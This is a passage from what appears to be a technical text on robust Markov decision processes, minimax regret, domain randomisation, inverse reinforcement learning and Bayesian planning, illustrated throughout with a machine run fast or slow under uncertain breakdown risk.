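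If the set of models is (s,a)-rectangular and includes its boundary, some policy that takes one fixed action in each state is optimal from every starting state. The planner also gets the same value whether the opponent moves first or second.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) points out that, as a side effect of this convenience, the planner gains nothing under rectangularity by reacting to how the uncertainty has turned out so far. An operator who has watched a machine run fast for a thousand hours without failing would normally conclude that p is low, but a robust plan does not use that evidence unless someone recomputes U.

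### When the best policy is random

Suppose the machine has two fast settings, A and B, each earning 2 an hour. Each has a breakdown probability between 0 and 0.2. In one version, the two probabilities are unrelated, and in the other, the operator knows they add up to 0.2.

| Policy | Worst case if the risks are unrelated | Worst case if they add up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 7.14 | 7.14 |
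| A or B with equal chance each hour | 7.14 | 10.53 |
| Always slow | 10 | 10 |

When the risks are unrelated, the opponent sets both to 0.2 and the operator should run slow. When the risks must add up to 0.2, the opponent can raise one only by lowering the other. An operator who chooses at random then faces an average risk of 0.1 whatever the opponent does, and running fast becomes better than running slow. The unrelated risks form an (s,a)-rectangular set, and the linked risks form one that is only s-rectangular.

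Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, note that limiting the opponent in this way typically gives better policies, for example when the set comes from data. The drawback is that every optimal policy may be random. Grand-Clément points out that a random policy can be hard to explain in healthcare, where it means choosing a patient's treatment partly by chance.

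An s-rectangular set must also be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, or the planner may need memory. In Grand-Clément's example, the planner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the planner does not know which is which. Without memory, the best policy is to choose at random every time, which gives an expected return of 2.37 at gamma = 0.9. A planner with memory can choose at random once and then always take the better action, which gives 4.29.

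Adding the mixtures to the set removes this advantage. The opponent can then pick a model in which both actions lead to the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn.

### When uncertainty links different states

Suppose the machine alternates between day and night shifts and is equally likely to start with either. In the log, breakdowns occur in 10% of fast hours on average, but the shift in which each occurred is not recorded. The breakdown probabilities for the two shifts therefore add up to 0.2, but nobody knows how much of the risk belongs to each.

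The true worst case for always running fast is 10.28, when all the risk falls on one shift, and this is better than the 10 from running slow. But the set is not rectangular, because the probability by day determines the probability by night. The smallest rectangular set that contains it also allows both probabilities to be 0.2 at once. This lowers the worst case for running fast to 7.14, so a planner using the rectangular set runs slow even though running fast has the better true worst case.

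Such links are common, and *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists shared parameters and joint confidence regions among their sources. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares enclosing a linked set in an s-rectangular one to fitting a box around a ball. As the number of states grows, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the linked set can become exponentially larger in volume. Volume is only a rough guide to the loss in value, though, since many of the extra models may not lower the worst-case value.

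Planning directly with the linked set is hard in general. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, which Grand-Clément proves with a network of one-way streets where the policy has no choices to make. The opponent sets the probability of taking each street. The probabilities for the streets leaving each junction must add up to 1, and so must those for the streets entering it. The condition on the streets entering links the junctions to each other.

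Only the starting junction gives a reward, so the opponent minimizes the value by delaying each return for as long as possible. The value reaches its theoretical minimum exactly when some route visits every junction once and then returns to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, so finding the worst case is at least as hard.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which a Bellman equation gives the correct worst case under all rewards. Some linked sets also work if the rewards do not depend on the next state, such as those that treat every transition as a known mixture of a few unknown factors. But the paper also shows that for each linked set that works, a rectangular set gives the same worst-case values. A planner who wants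 to benefit from links between states must therefore give up the Bellman equation or accept an approximation.

### Building the set from data

Most uncertainty sets contain all next-state probabilities within some distance of an estimate P̂. With the L1 distance, the condition is

Σ |P(s') − P̂(s')| ≤ 2σ.

This lets the opponent move up to σ of the probability between states. The worst case is easy to find because the opponent takes probability from the most valuable next states and gives it to the least valuable one until σ is used up. For the machine, the range from 0.05 to 0.2 corresponds to an estimate of 0.125 and σ = 0.075. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, under which moving probability to a similar state uses less of the allowance than moving it to a very different one.

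Confidence regions are a principled way to choose the size. If U contains the true T with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the true value of the robust policy is no lower than its computed worst case. Suppose breakdowns occurred in 5% of n recorded fast hours. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a 95% range of 0.05 ± 1.36/√n:

| Fast hours recorded | Upper end of the range for p | Worst case for always fast | Robust choice |
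|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 7.48 | Slow |
| 400 | 0.118 | 9.70 | Slow |
| 1,000 | 0.093 | 10.89 | Fast |
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 12.72 | Fast |

The robust planner switches to fast at about 500 hours. If the estimate of 0.05 is right, running slow until then has a regret of 3.79. Accepting 80% confidence instead of 95% lowers the requirement to about 310 hours but weakens the guarantee. Only the upper end of the range affects the plan, because the opponent always picks the highest p.

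Larger problems need wider ranges because the guarantee requires all the ranges to be right at once. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and two possible next states for each state-action pair, every range becomes about 1.9 times as wide. This makes rectangular sets even more overcautious, since the opponent can use the worst end of all 10,000 ranges together.

Confidence regions account for sampling error but not for bias in the log about the effects of actions. If the previous operator ran only the sturdiest machines fast, the recorded breakdown rate at high speed is too low, however many hours the log contains. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) derives uncertainty sets from observational data and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. It then plans with the same robust Bellman equation.

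### Faster algorithms

The choice of distance also affects how hard the problem is to solve exactly. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, studied (s,a)-rectangular sets with a fixed discount factor. They proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for the L1 distance and for the L∞ distance, which limits the largest change in any single probability. Strongly polynomial means that the number of arithmetic steps grows as a power of the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the inputs have.

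For the Euclidean distance, finding an exact solution is provably at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. No polynomial-time method for that problem was known when this was proved. Value iteration still finds approximate answers easily for all these distances.

In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) extended the fast exact results to more uncertainty sets, including Wasserstein sets. They also showed how to write a robust MDP as a single linear program of manageable size if linear constraints define the (s,a)-rectangular set and the discount factor is fixed. Adding the worst case directly to the usual linear program for MDPs can make the problem nonconvex, so they write the successive steps of policy iteration into the program instead.

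For s-rectangular sets, Ho and colleagues reduce each Bellman update to a few simple projection problems. Their methods run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary MDPs. This makes the s-rectangular model, the less cautious of the two rectangular models, much more practical.

### Worst cases over rewards

If T is known and only the rewards are uncertain, the set does not have to be rectangular, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. With a finite list of candidate reward functions, a linear program can find the policy with the highest worst-case value across the list. Liu and colleagues' method for countering reward hacking uses the same criterion.

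Rectangularity is needed again when both the reward and transition functions are uncertain. The problem is harder still if the reward depends on the next state, because the expected reward then contains products of uncertain rewards and uncertain probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case in this case can be NP-hard, even for an s-rectangular set.

### Too much caution, and minimax regret

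Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, warn that worst-case planning can produce policies that do poorly in most of the plausible models. An alternative is minimax regret. For each model in U, it compares the policy with the best policy for that model, and it then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

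min over π of max over T in U of [ V*(T) − J(π, T) ],

where V*(T) is the best achievable value under T. For the two fixed policies on the machine, the regrets are:

| Policy | Regret if p = 0.05 | Regret if p = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Always slow | 3.79 | 0 | 3.79 |

Minimax regret therefore favours running fast, whereas the worst-case criterion favours running slow. Rigter and colleagues note that randomising can hedge between the possible models. If the operator runs fast with probability 0.41 each hour, the maximum regret is only 1.89.

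The right criterion depends on how much the factory can afford to lose. If any value below 9 would bankrupt it, only running slow is safe, even though that choice has the larger maximum regret. If it can absorb a shortfall, running slow is hard to justify unless p = 0.2 is clearly the likelier value, because it gives up a possible gain of 3.79 to avoid a possible loss of 2.86.

*Learning Against Nature* (2026) gives another argument for minimax regret, using a model of someone who learns from data of unknown quality. The worst case is that the data contain no information, so a worst-case planner ignores them. Minimax regret counts the loss from ignoring data that turn out to be useful.

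Minimax regret also depends on the extremes of U, so using it does not correct for a badly chosen set. If the upper end of the range for p rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the largest regret of always running fast becomes 4.59, and the minimax-regret choice between the two fixed policies switches from fast to slow.

Minimax regret is also harder to compute. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the best single fixed policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of models. Rigter and colleagues use an approximation in which the opponent may switch models every n steps. A larger n limits how freely the opponent can combine the worst parts of different models, but takes more computation.

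Sometimes the true model becomes known just before the work starts. A rescue team may learn which roads are blocked when it arrives, but it has to train in advance. Lutz and colleagues therefore prepare a few policies and choose among them once the model is known. In their tests, adding a second policy reduced the largest regret more than any later addition did, often to nearly zero. In the machine example, two policies remove all regret. The machine runs fast if a final inspection shows that p is below 1/9, and slow otherwise.

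### Domain randomisation and the reality gap

Robots usually train in simulators because real trials are slow and can break things. The difference between a simulator and the hardware is called the reality gap. Domain randomisation addresses this gap by randomly drawing new values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor delay in each training run. Training maximises the policy's average value over these simulators instead of its worst-case value.

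The average depends on how often each simulator appears. If half the simulated machines have p = 0.05 and the other half have p = 0.2, always running fast is worth 10.47 on average, so training favours running fast. If p is spread evenly between those values, the average is 9.75 and training favours running slow. The engineer who chooses the distribution may therefore decide the policy without noticing.

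In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand to one target position after another. The researchers then counted how many targets in a row the real hand reached before failing, up to a limit of 50. They ran ten trials for each version of the training:

| What varied in training | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including physics, sensor noise and unmodelled effects | 13 | 18.8 |
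| Everything except physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.1 |

Randomisation clearly helped, but the results of the best version ranged from 1 to 50. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three years to reach the same simulated performance without it. Policies with memory did much better than those without, probably because they could adjust to the particular hand during a trial.

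Simulation training has since become standard for walking robots, and many of the resulting policies run on hardware without further training. Adding more randomisation may make a policy too cautious to do well on the real robot, because the policy has to work in every simulator. Swift, a racing drone, was trained in a simulator whose errors were corrected using recordings of real flights. In 2023, it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

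Skills for handling objects are harder to transfer from simulation to reality, because small errors in simulated friction or contact can determine whether a grip holds. Soft materials such as cloth are also difficult to simulate. The learned video models from the previous section are one attempt to close the gap between simulation and reality. Randomisation gives no guarantee for conditions outside the range the engineer chose, and even within that range, a policy that performs well on average can still fail in rare cases.

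## Inferring rewards from behaviour

People who cannot write down a reward function for a task can often still do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formulated the problem for MDPs and proposed using IRL to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out which reward a natural system maximises.

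In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Developers at Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their reward function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

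### Optimality as a set of inequalities

Suppose first that the demonstrator's policy π is optimal. Then no change of action in any state can raise its value, so for every state s and action a

R(s, π(s)) + gamma · Σ T(s' | s, π(s)) V(s') ≥ R(s, a) + gamma · Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s'),

where V is the value of π. If the observer knows T and π, then V is linear in the rewards, and the rewards that explain the behaviour are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities.

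Take an operator who always runs the machine slow. The observer knows that a slow hour earns 1 and a broken machine earns 0, but not the reward f for a fast hour. At gamma = 0.9, the inequality for the working state is 10 ≥ f + 0.9(1 − p) · 10, which gives the same threshold as in the example of reward-free exploration:

f ≤ 1 + 9p.

At p = 0.2, the fast reward can be anything up to 2.8. The true value of 2 fits, but so does −50.

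If the observer knows none of the rewards, a reward of zero for everything also fits the observed behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion for choosing among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. They favoured rewards under which the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards.

### Matching feature counts

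A learner that only needs to perform well may not need the right reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts (the expected discounted totals of the features), so two policies with equal counts have equal values, whatever the weights are.

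Their algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature counts from the recordings.
2. Start a list with any policy and compute its counts.
3. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
4. If the margin is at most epsilon, stop. Otherwise compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

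When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has a value within epsilon of the demonstrator's, for any true reward weights of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after few rounds.

On the machine, let the features be fast hours and slow hours. At p = 0.2, an operator who always runs slow has counts of 0 and 10. If the list starts with the always-fast policy, whose counts are 3.57 and 0, step 3 gives a weight of −0.34 to fast hours and 0.94 to slow ones. The best policy for these weights is always slow, which matches the operator exactly, so the algorithm stops. But the learned reward gives fast hours a negative value, when they really earn twice as much as slow ones.

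### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random mixture, as measured by entropy, so that the learner assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond the counts. If nothing in the environment is random, the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a run whose total is 1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

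A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random transitions. With a weight of 1 on entropy, the demonstrator's policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + gamma · Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s') and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). The logarithm acts as a softened maximum over actions. The policy takes every action sometimes and better actions more often.

To fit the weights θ of the features:

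1. Guess θ.
2. Solve the equations above for the policy, much as value iteration does.
3. Compute the policy's expected feature counts.
4. Add to θ a small multiple of the demonstrator's counts minus the policy's counts, and return to step 2.

The difference in step 4 is the gradient. If the demonstrator drives near other cars less often than the current policy does, the weight on being near other cars goes down. Fitting stops when the counts match.

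With the true rewards and p = 0.2, this model predicts that the operator runs the machine fast in 22.2% of working hours, if the broken state offers no choice. The table shows the gradient for three guesses at the fast reward, with the other rewards known:

| Guess for the fast reward | Chance of running fast | Policy's discounted fast hours | Operator's discounted fast hours | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
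| 1 | 11.7% | 0.97 | 1.59 | +0.62 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0 |
| 3 | 35.6% | 2.17 | 1.59 | −0.58 |

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the loss behind this gradient is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions instead gives the same answer with unlimited data, but that problem need not be convex when transitions are random.

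They also prove that, for rewards that are linear in the features, the gap in fit between the learned reward and the best available one shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank like 1/√n. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations rather than a hundred times as many. The result still holds when no reward in the chosen class explains the demonstrator's behaviour, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward in that class, which may not be what the demonstrator wants.

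Adversarial methods replace the fixed features with a neural network. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the network learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for steps that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour trace this method and maximum causal entropy IRL to the same problem, finding the reward under which the demonstrator's performance is closest to optimal. Adversarial methods imitate well, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that they recover the reward itself only under strong conditions, such as state-only rewards and deterministic transitions.

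### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Even unlimited demonstrations are consistent with several reward functions. The simplest ambiguity is scale, because doubling every reward does not change which policies are optimal. For a noisy demonstrator, doubling both the rewards and the weight on entropy leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the scale can be inferred only if that weight is known.

Potential shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged. It allows a trivial explanation of any noisy demonstrator's behaviour, in which the reward for each action is log π(a | s), the logarithm of its observed frequency. For the operator who runs fast 22.2% of the time, this gives −1.50 for a fast hour, −0.25 for a slow one and 0 for a broken machine. These rewards differ from 2, 1 and 0 only by potential shaping, so at p = 0.2 always slow is still worth 2.86 more than always fast. The logarithms are therefore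 enough to compare policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

Reward can also move between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this S'-redistribution. At p = 0.2, a fast hour might earn 2 whether or not the machine breaks, or 2.5 if it survives and 0 if it breaks, or 0 if it survives and 10 if it breaks. All three average 2, so no behaviour at p = 0.2 can distinguish them.

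*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for the standard noisy models with a known amount of randomness, shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same. Neither affects how policies rank under the original T and gamma. An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because its behaviour shows which policies are best but almost never how the others rank.

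The inferred reward can lead to bad decisions in a different environment. Suppose an engineer makes the machine sturdier, so that p falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Running fast is now best, but a planner that uses the logarithms as rewards still runs the machine slowly. If p instead rose above about 0.55, the same planner would run the machine fast to break it, because a working machine earns a negative reward every hour and a broken one earns 0.

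Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that after any change in the transitions T, however small, rewards that explain the same behaviour in the original environment can be as far apart as 1 in the new one. The same is true of any change in the discount factor gamma, as long as the agent's actions affect the transitions somewhere.

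Redistribution shows how this can happen. Suppose a fast hour that ends in a breakdown earns k more than one that does not, and the average reward for a fast hour is 2 when p = 0.2. If p rises to 0.21, the average becomes 2 + 0.01k. With k = 1,000 it is 12 and the machine should run fast, while with k = −1,000 it is −8 and the machine should run slow. The behaviour does not rule out either value of k. Ruling them out takes something else, such as the knowledge that nobody would propose such rewards for a factory, or an algorithm that favours small numbers.

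Economists have faced this problem since the 1980s in models of how people make decisions over time. They use the same formula for noisy choice, but attribute the noise to influences the observer cannot see. They usually solve the problem by fixing the reward of one anchor action, such as doing nothing, in every state. In the machine example, the slow reward of 1 was the anchor. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If the observer wrongly fixes the slow reward at 0, the same behaviour implies a fast reward of −0.80. These rewards explain the operator's behaviour perfectly at p = 0.2 but again give the wrong policy at p = 0.05.

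*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other anchors, such as the average reward in each state, which might come from hospital records of past outcomes. Its method estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action, then solves one linear Bellman equation for the reward that fits the anchor.

### Watching the same person in several environments

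Observing behaviour in more environments can replace some of these assumptions. An operator who runs the machine slow at p = 0.2 reveals that f is at most 2.8. If the same operator runs a sturdier machine fast at p = 0.05, f must also be at least 1.45.

A noisy operator's behaviour reveals more about the rewards. With the true rewards, the maximum causal entropy model predicts fast running in 22.2% of working hours at p = 0.2 and 54.8% at p = 0.05. Each percentage gives one equation in two unknowns: how much more a fast hour earns than a slow one, and how much more a slow hour earns than a broken one. Solving the two equations gives 1 for both unknowns, without any anchor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, it shows that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the transitions differ sufficiently.

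Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so it matters which environments the observer picks. For an optimal operator with f between 1.45 and 2.8, a machine with p = 0.125 is a good choice, because its threshold of 2.125 cuts the range in half. A machine with p = 0.5 would not narrow the range, since the operator would run it slow for any f in the range.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. The learner first requests demonstrations in every available environment. Once its estimate is reliable enough, it requests them in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the largest loss in any of the environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations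 than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. It assumes that the features and the demonstrator's amount of randomness are known. If the demonstrator does not fit the model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the mismatch.

### When the observer has the wrong transitions

IRL removes the need for a known reward, but the inequality f ≤ 1 + 9p still depends on p. Suppose the operator knows that p is 0.2 and runs slow, while the observer believes that p is 0.05. The observer concludes that f is at most 1.45, which excludes the true value of 2, and mistakes the operator's caution about breakdowns for a lack of interest in output.

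The noisy model has the same problem. An observer who sees the machine run fast in 22.2% of hours infers a reward of 0.31 if they believe p = 0.05, and 5.38 if they believe p = 0.5. A planner that uses the inferred reward with the same wrong p̂ correctly runs the machine slow, because the two errors cancel. But a planner that combines 5.38 with the correct p of 0.2 runs the machine fast, so correcting the transition model alone makes the policy worse.

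Assuming the wrong discount factor leads to similar errors. The general form of the inequality is f ≤ 1 + p · gamma/(1 − gamma). If an operator with gamma = 0.99 runs slow at p = 0.05, the correct conclusion is that f is at most 5.95. An observer who assumes gamma = 0.9 would conclude that f is at most 1.45.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the standard behavioural models, even the smallest error in T or gamma means that the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. Two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. They find the result for gamma especially surprising, because researchers often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily.

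These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including absurd ones with a k of 1,000. When the slow and broken rewards are anchored, an error of 0.01 in p̂ moves the bound on f by only 0.09. So a small error in T need not be disastrous if the anchors are right.

### Errors in the behavioural model

IRL also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions follow from their rewards. Common choices are exact optimality, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(beta · Q(s, a)), where Q is the value of the action if the demonstrator acts optimally from then on, and a larger beta means fewer mistakes. In the maximum causal entropy model, the value of an action is instead calculated on the assumption that the demonstrator's later choices will be noisy too.

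Skalse and Abate work out exactly which demonstrators each model can misdescribe without harm:

| Assumed model | Still gives the right optimal policies if | Still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No error at all | Not guaranteed even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | The demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only beta is wrong |
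| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |

Errors in the Boltzmann model therefore do fairly little harm if the learner only needs to find the best policy in the same environment. If it needs more than that, the exact form of the noise matters. A Boltzmann-rational operator with beta = 1 runs the machine fast in 31% of hours at p = 0.2. An observer who applies the maximum causal entropy model to this behaviour infers a fast reward of 2.67 instead of 2. This is still below 2.8, so the planner correctly runs the machine slow, but it would wrongly run a machine with p = 0.17 fast.

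Another theorem is that even a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, under any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof uses rewards close to zero, for which the demonstrator hardly cares what happens. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding these rewards.

People depart from all three models in more systematic ways. They tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and they often avoid risk. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), which found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces these errors.

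### Learning rewards and rationality together

An obvious response is to learn the behavioural model from the same data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this cannot work without further assumptions. A policy is the joint product of a reward and a way of planning, and many pairs produce the same policy. An operator who always runs slow might be

- maximising the true reward, which is 2 for a fast hour, 1 for a slow one and 0 for a broken machine;
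- minimising the opposite reward, which is −2, −1 and 0;
- running slow out of habit, whatever the rewards are.

All three accounts make the same predictions about the operator, but they have opposite implications for how to help. On the second account, for example, the operator would be better off with a broken machine.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity is not enough to pick out the sensible explanation of behaviour. Redescribing a maximiser of one reward as a minimiser of its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, and the explanation "always does this, whatever the reward" is simpler than most theories of human psychology. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that favours jointly simple explanations always has degenerate solutions available.

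The theorem applies to inference from behaviour alone, so responses to it add assumptions or other data. Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions", for example that people are not systematically trying to get what they don't want. Researchers could also observe people on tasks where the reward is known, learn how they plan, and use that model on tasks where the reward is unknown. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planning model and the reward in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that people make the same mistakes on both kinds of task.

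A weaker assumption only limits how badly the demonstrator performs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared maximum regret. Each declared maximum adds a linear inequality on the rewards, and the algorithm keeps the rewards that satisfy all of the inequalities. The method needs no theory of why people make mistakes. Unless the limit on regret is very loose, it rules out demonstrators who pursue the opposite of their goals.

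For example, suppose that at p = 0.2 one operator always runs slow, with a regret of at most 1, and another always runs fast, with a regret of at most 3. Always running slow is worth 10, and always running fast is worth f/0.28. The slow operator's regret bound means that always running fast is worth at most 11, so f is at most 3.08. The fast operator's bound means that it is worth at least 7, so f is at least 1.96. The lower limit comes from the fast operator, who makes the wrong choice every hour, and could not have come from the good operator's behaviour.

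Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can be enough to recover the rewards under which the best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward. Maximum-entropy and ranking methods can retain a fixed error on the same kind of data, because they tend to assign higher reward to whatever demonstrators do often. The declared limits on regret must be correct, though. Declaring a maximum regret of 2 for the fast operator, whose actual regret is 2.86, would require f to be at least 2.24, which would exclude the true value.

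### Demonstrations from a different environment

A demonstrator and a learner may also face different transitions, for example when a robot learns to drive from a person in a different car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, but not the demonstrator's actions, because the right action for a goal can depend on the transitions.

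Suppose the demonstrator's machine has p = 0.05 and the learner's has p = 0.2. The demonstrator always runs fast, so its machine works for 6.9 discounted hours. The learner matches those 6.9 hours by running fast in a quarter of its working hours, and earns 8.62 under the true reward. If the demonstrator's machine had been like the learner's, the demonstrator would have run slow, and the learner would have earned 10 by matching that.

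Viano and colleagues bound this kind of loss by

gamma · Rmax · d / (1 − gamma)²,

where Rmax is the largest reward in absolute value and d is the largest L1 distance between the two sets of next-state probabilities. The bound is tight in the worst case and grows with the square of the effective horizon, as the simulation lemma does. In some environments, the learner has no policy at all that matches the demonstrator's visits, and they give a test for this.

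Their remedy borrows from robust planning. The learner trains against an opponent that can replace up to a share 1 − α of each transition distribution with a distribution of its choice. The resulting transitions form an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set around the learner's own, which they hope contains the demonstrator's. In their experiments, the robust method was more stable under mismatched transitions than ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. The remedy is only partial, because someone still has to choose α and the method doesn't identify the mismatch it protects against.

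### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

A demonstrator acts on what they believe about the transitions, which may differ from both the truth and the observer's model. The p in f ≤ 1 + 9p is therefore the operator's estimate. An operator who always runs slow may think that a fast hour earns 2 and has a one in five chance of breaking the machine, or that it earns 1.2 and has a one in forty chance.

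Rawat and Rust point out that a policy generally contains far fewer numbers than the rewards and beliefs behind it. Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and estimate only the rewards. When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead take it as known and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the reward and inferred what servers believe about the effect of serving in each direction. Likewise, if the observer of the machine knows that f is 2, slow running shows that the operator believes p is at least 1/9.

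Knowing an agent's reward may not be enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment, even if its beliefs about the present one are correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. The system knows the effects of both treatments in its training environment, and an observer knows what it maximises. The disease also depends on blood pressure, and the system now has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value.

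In the example, only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure. The system's preference between the treatments is the difference in their expected benefit, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the observer can only narrow it to between −0.4 and 0.8. Two causal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot tell which one the system has learned, and a different treatment is better under each.

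Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after such a change. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in training. If every patient in training had already had the fixed blood pressure, the past outcomes would determine which treatment the system prefers.

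## Planning with probabilities over rewards and transitions

A Bayesian planner gives each candidate model a probability, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and maximises the average value. Suppose the machine's operator thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2. At gamma = 0.9, as in the domain randomisation example, always running fast is worth 10.47 on average and always running slow is worth 10, so this operator runs fast, whereas the worst-case planner ran slow.

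### Hidden states and beliefs

The operator can treat the unknown p as a part of the state that nobody sees. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state, but not the state itself. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

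b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) · Σ T(s' | s, a) · b(s),

where O is the probability of the observation and the sum runs over the previous states. The belief holds everything in the history that matters for the future, so it can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP.

A fast hour passes without a breakdown with probability 0.95 if p = 0.05 and 0.8 if p = 0.2. If the two values start out equally likely, one fast hour without a breakdown raises the probability that p = 0.05 to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.4) = 54%, and ten raise it to 85%. A breakdown in the first hour lowers it to 20%. Slow hours leave it unchanged because their outcomes don't depend on p.

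### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

If the hidden part of the state is the transition model itself, the result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* gives its Bellman equation as

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + gamma · Σ P(s' | s, b, a) · V(s', b') ].

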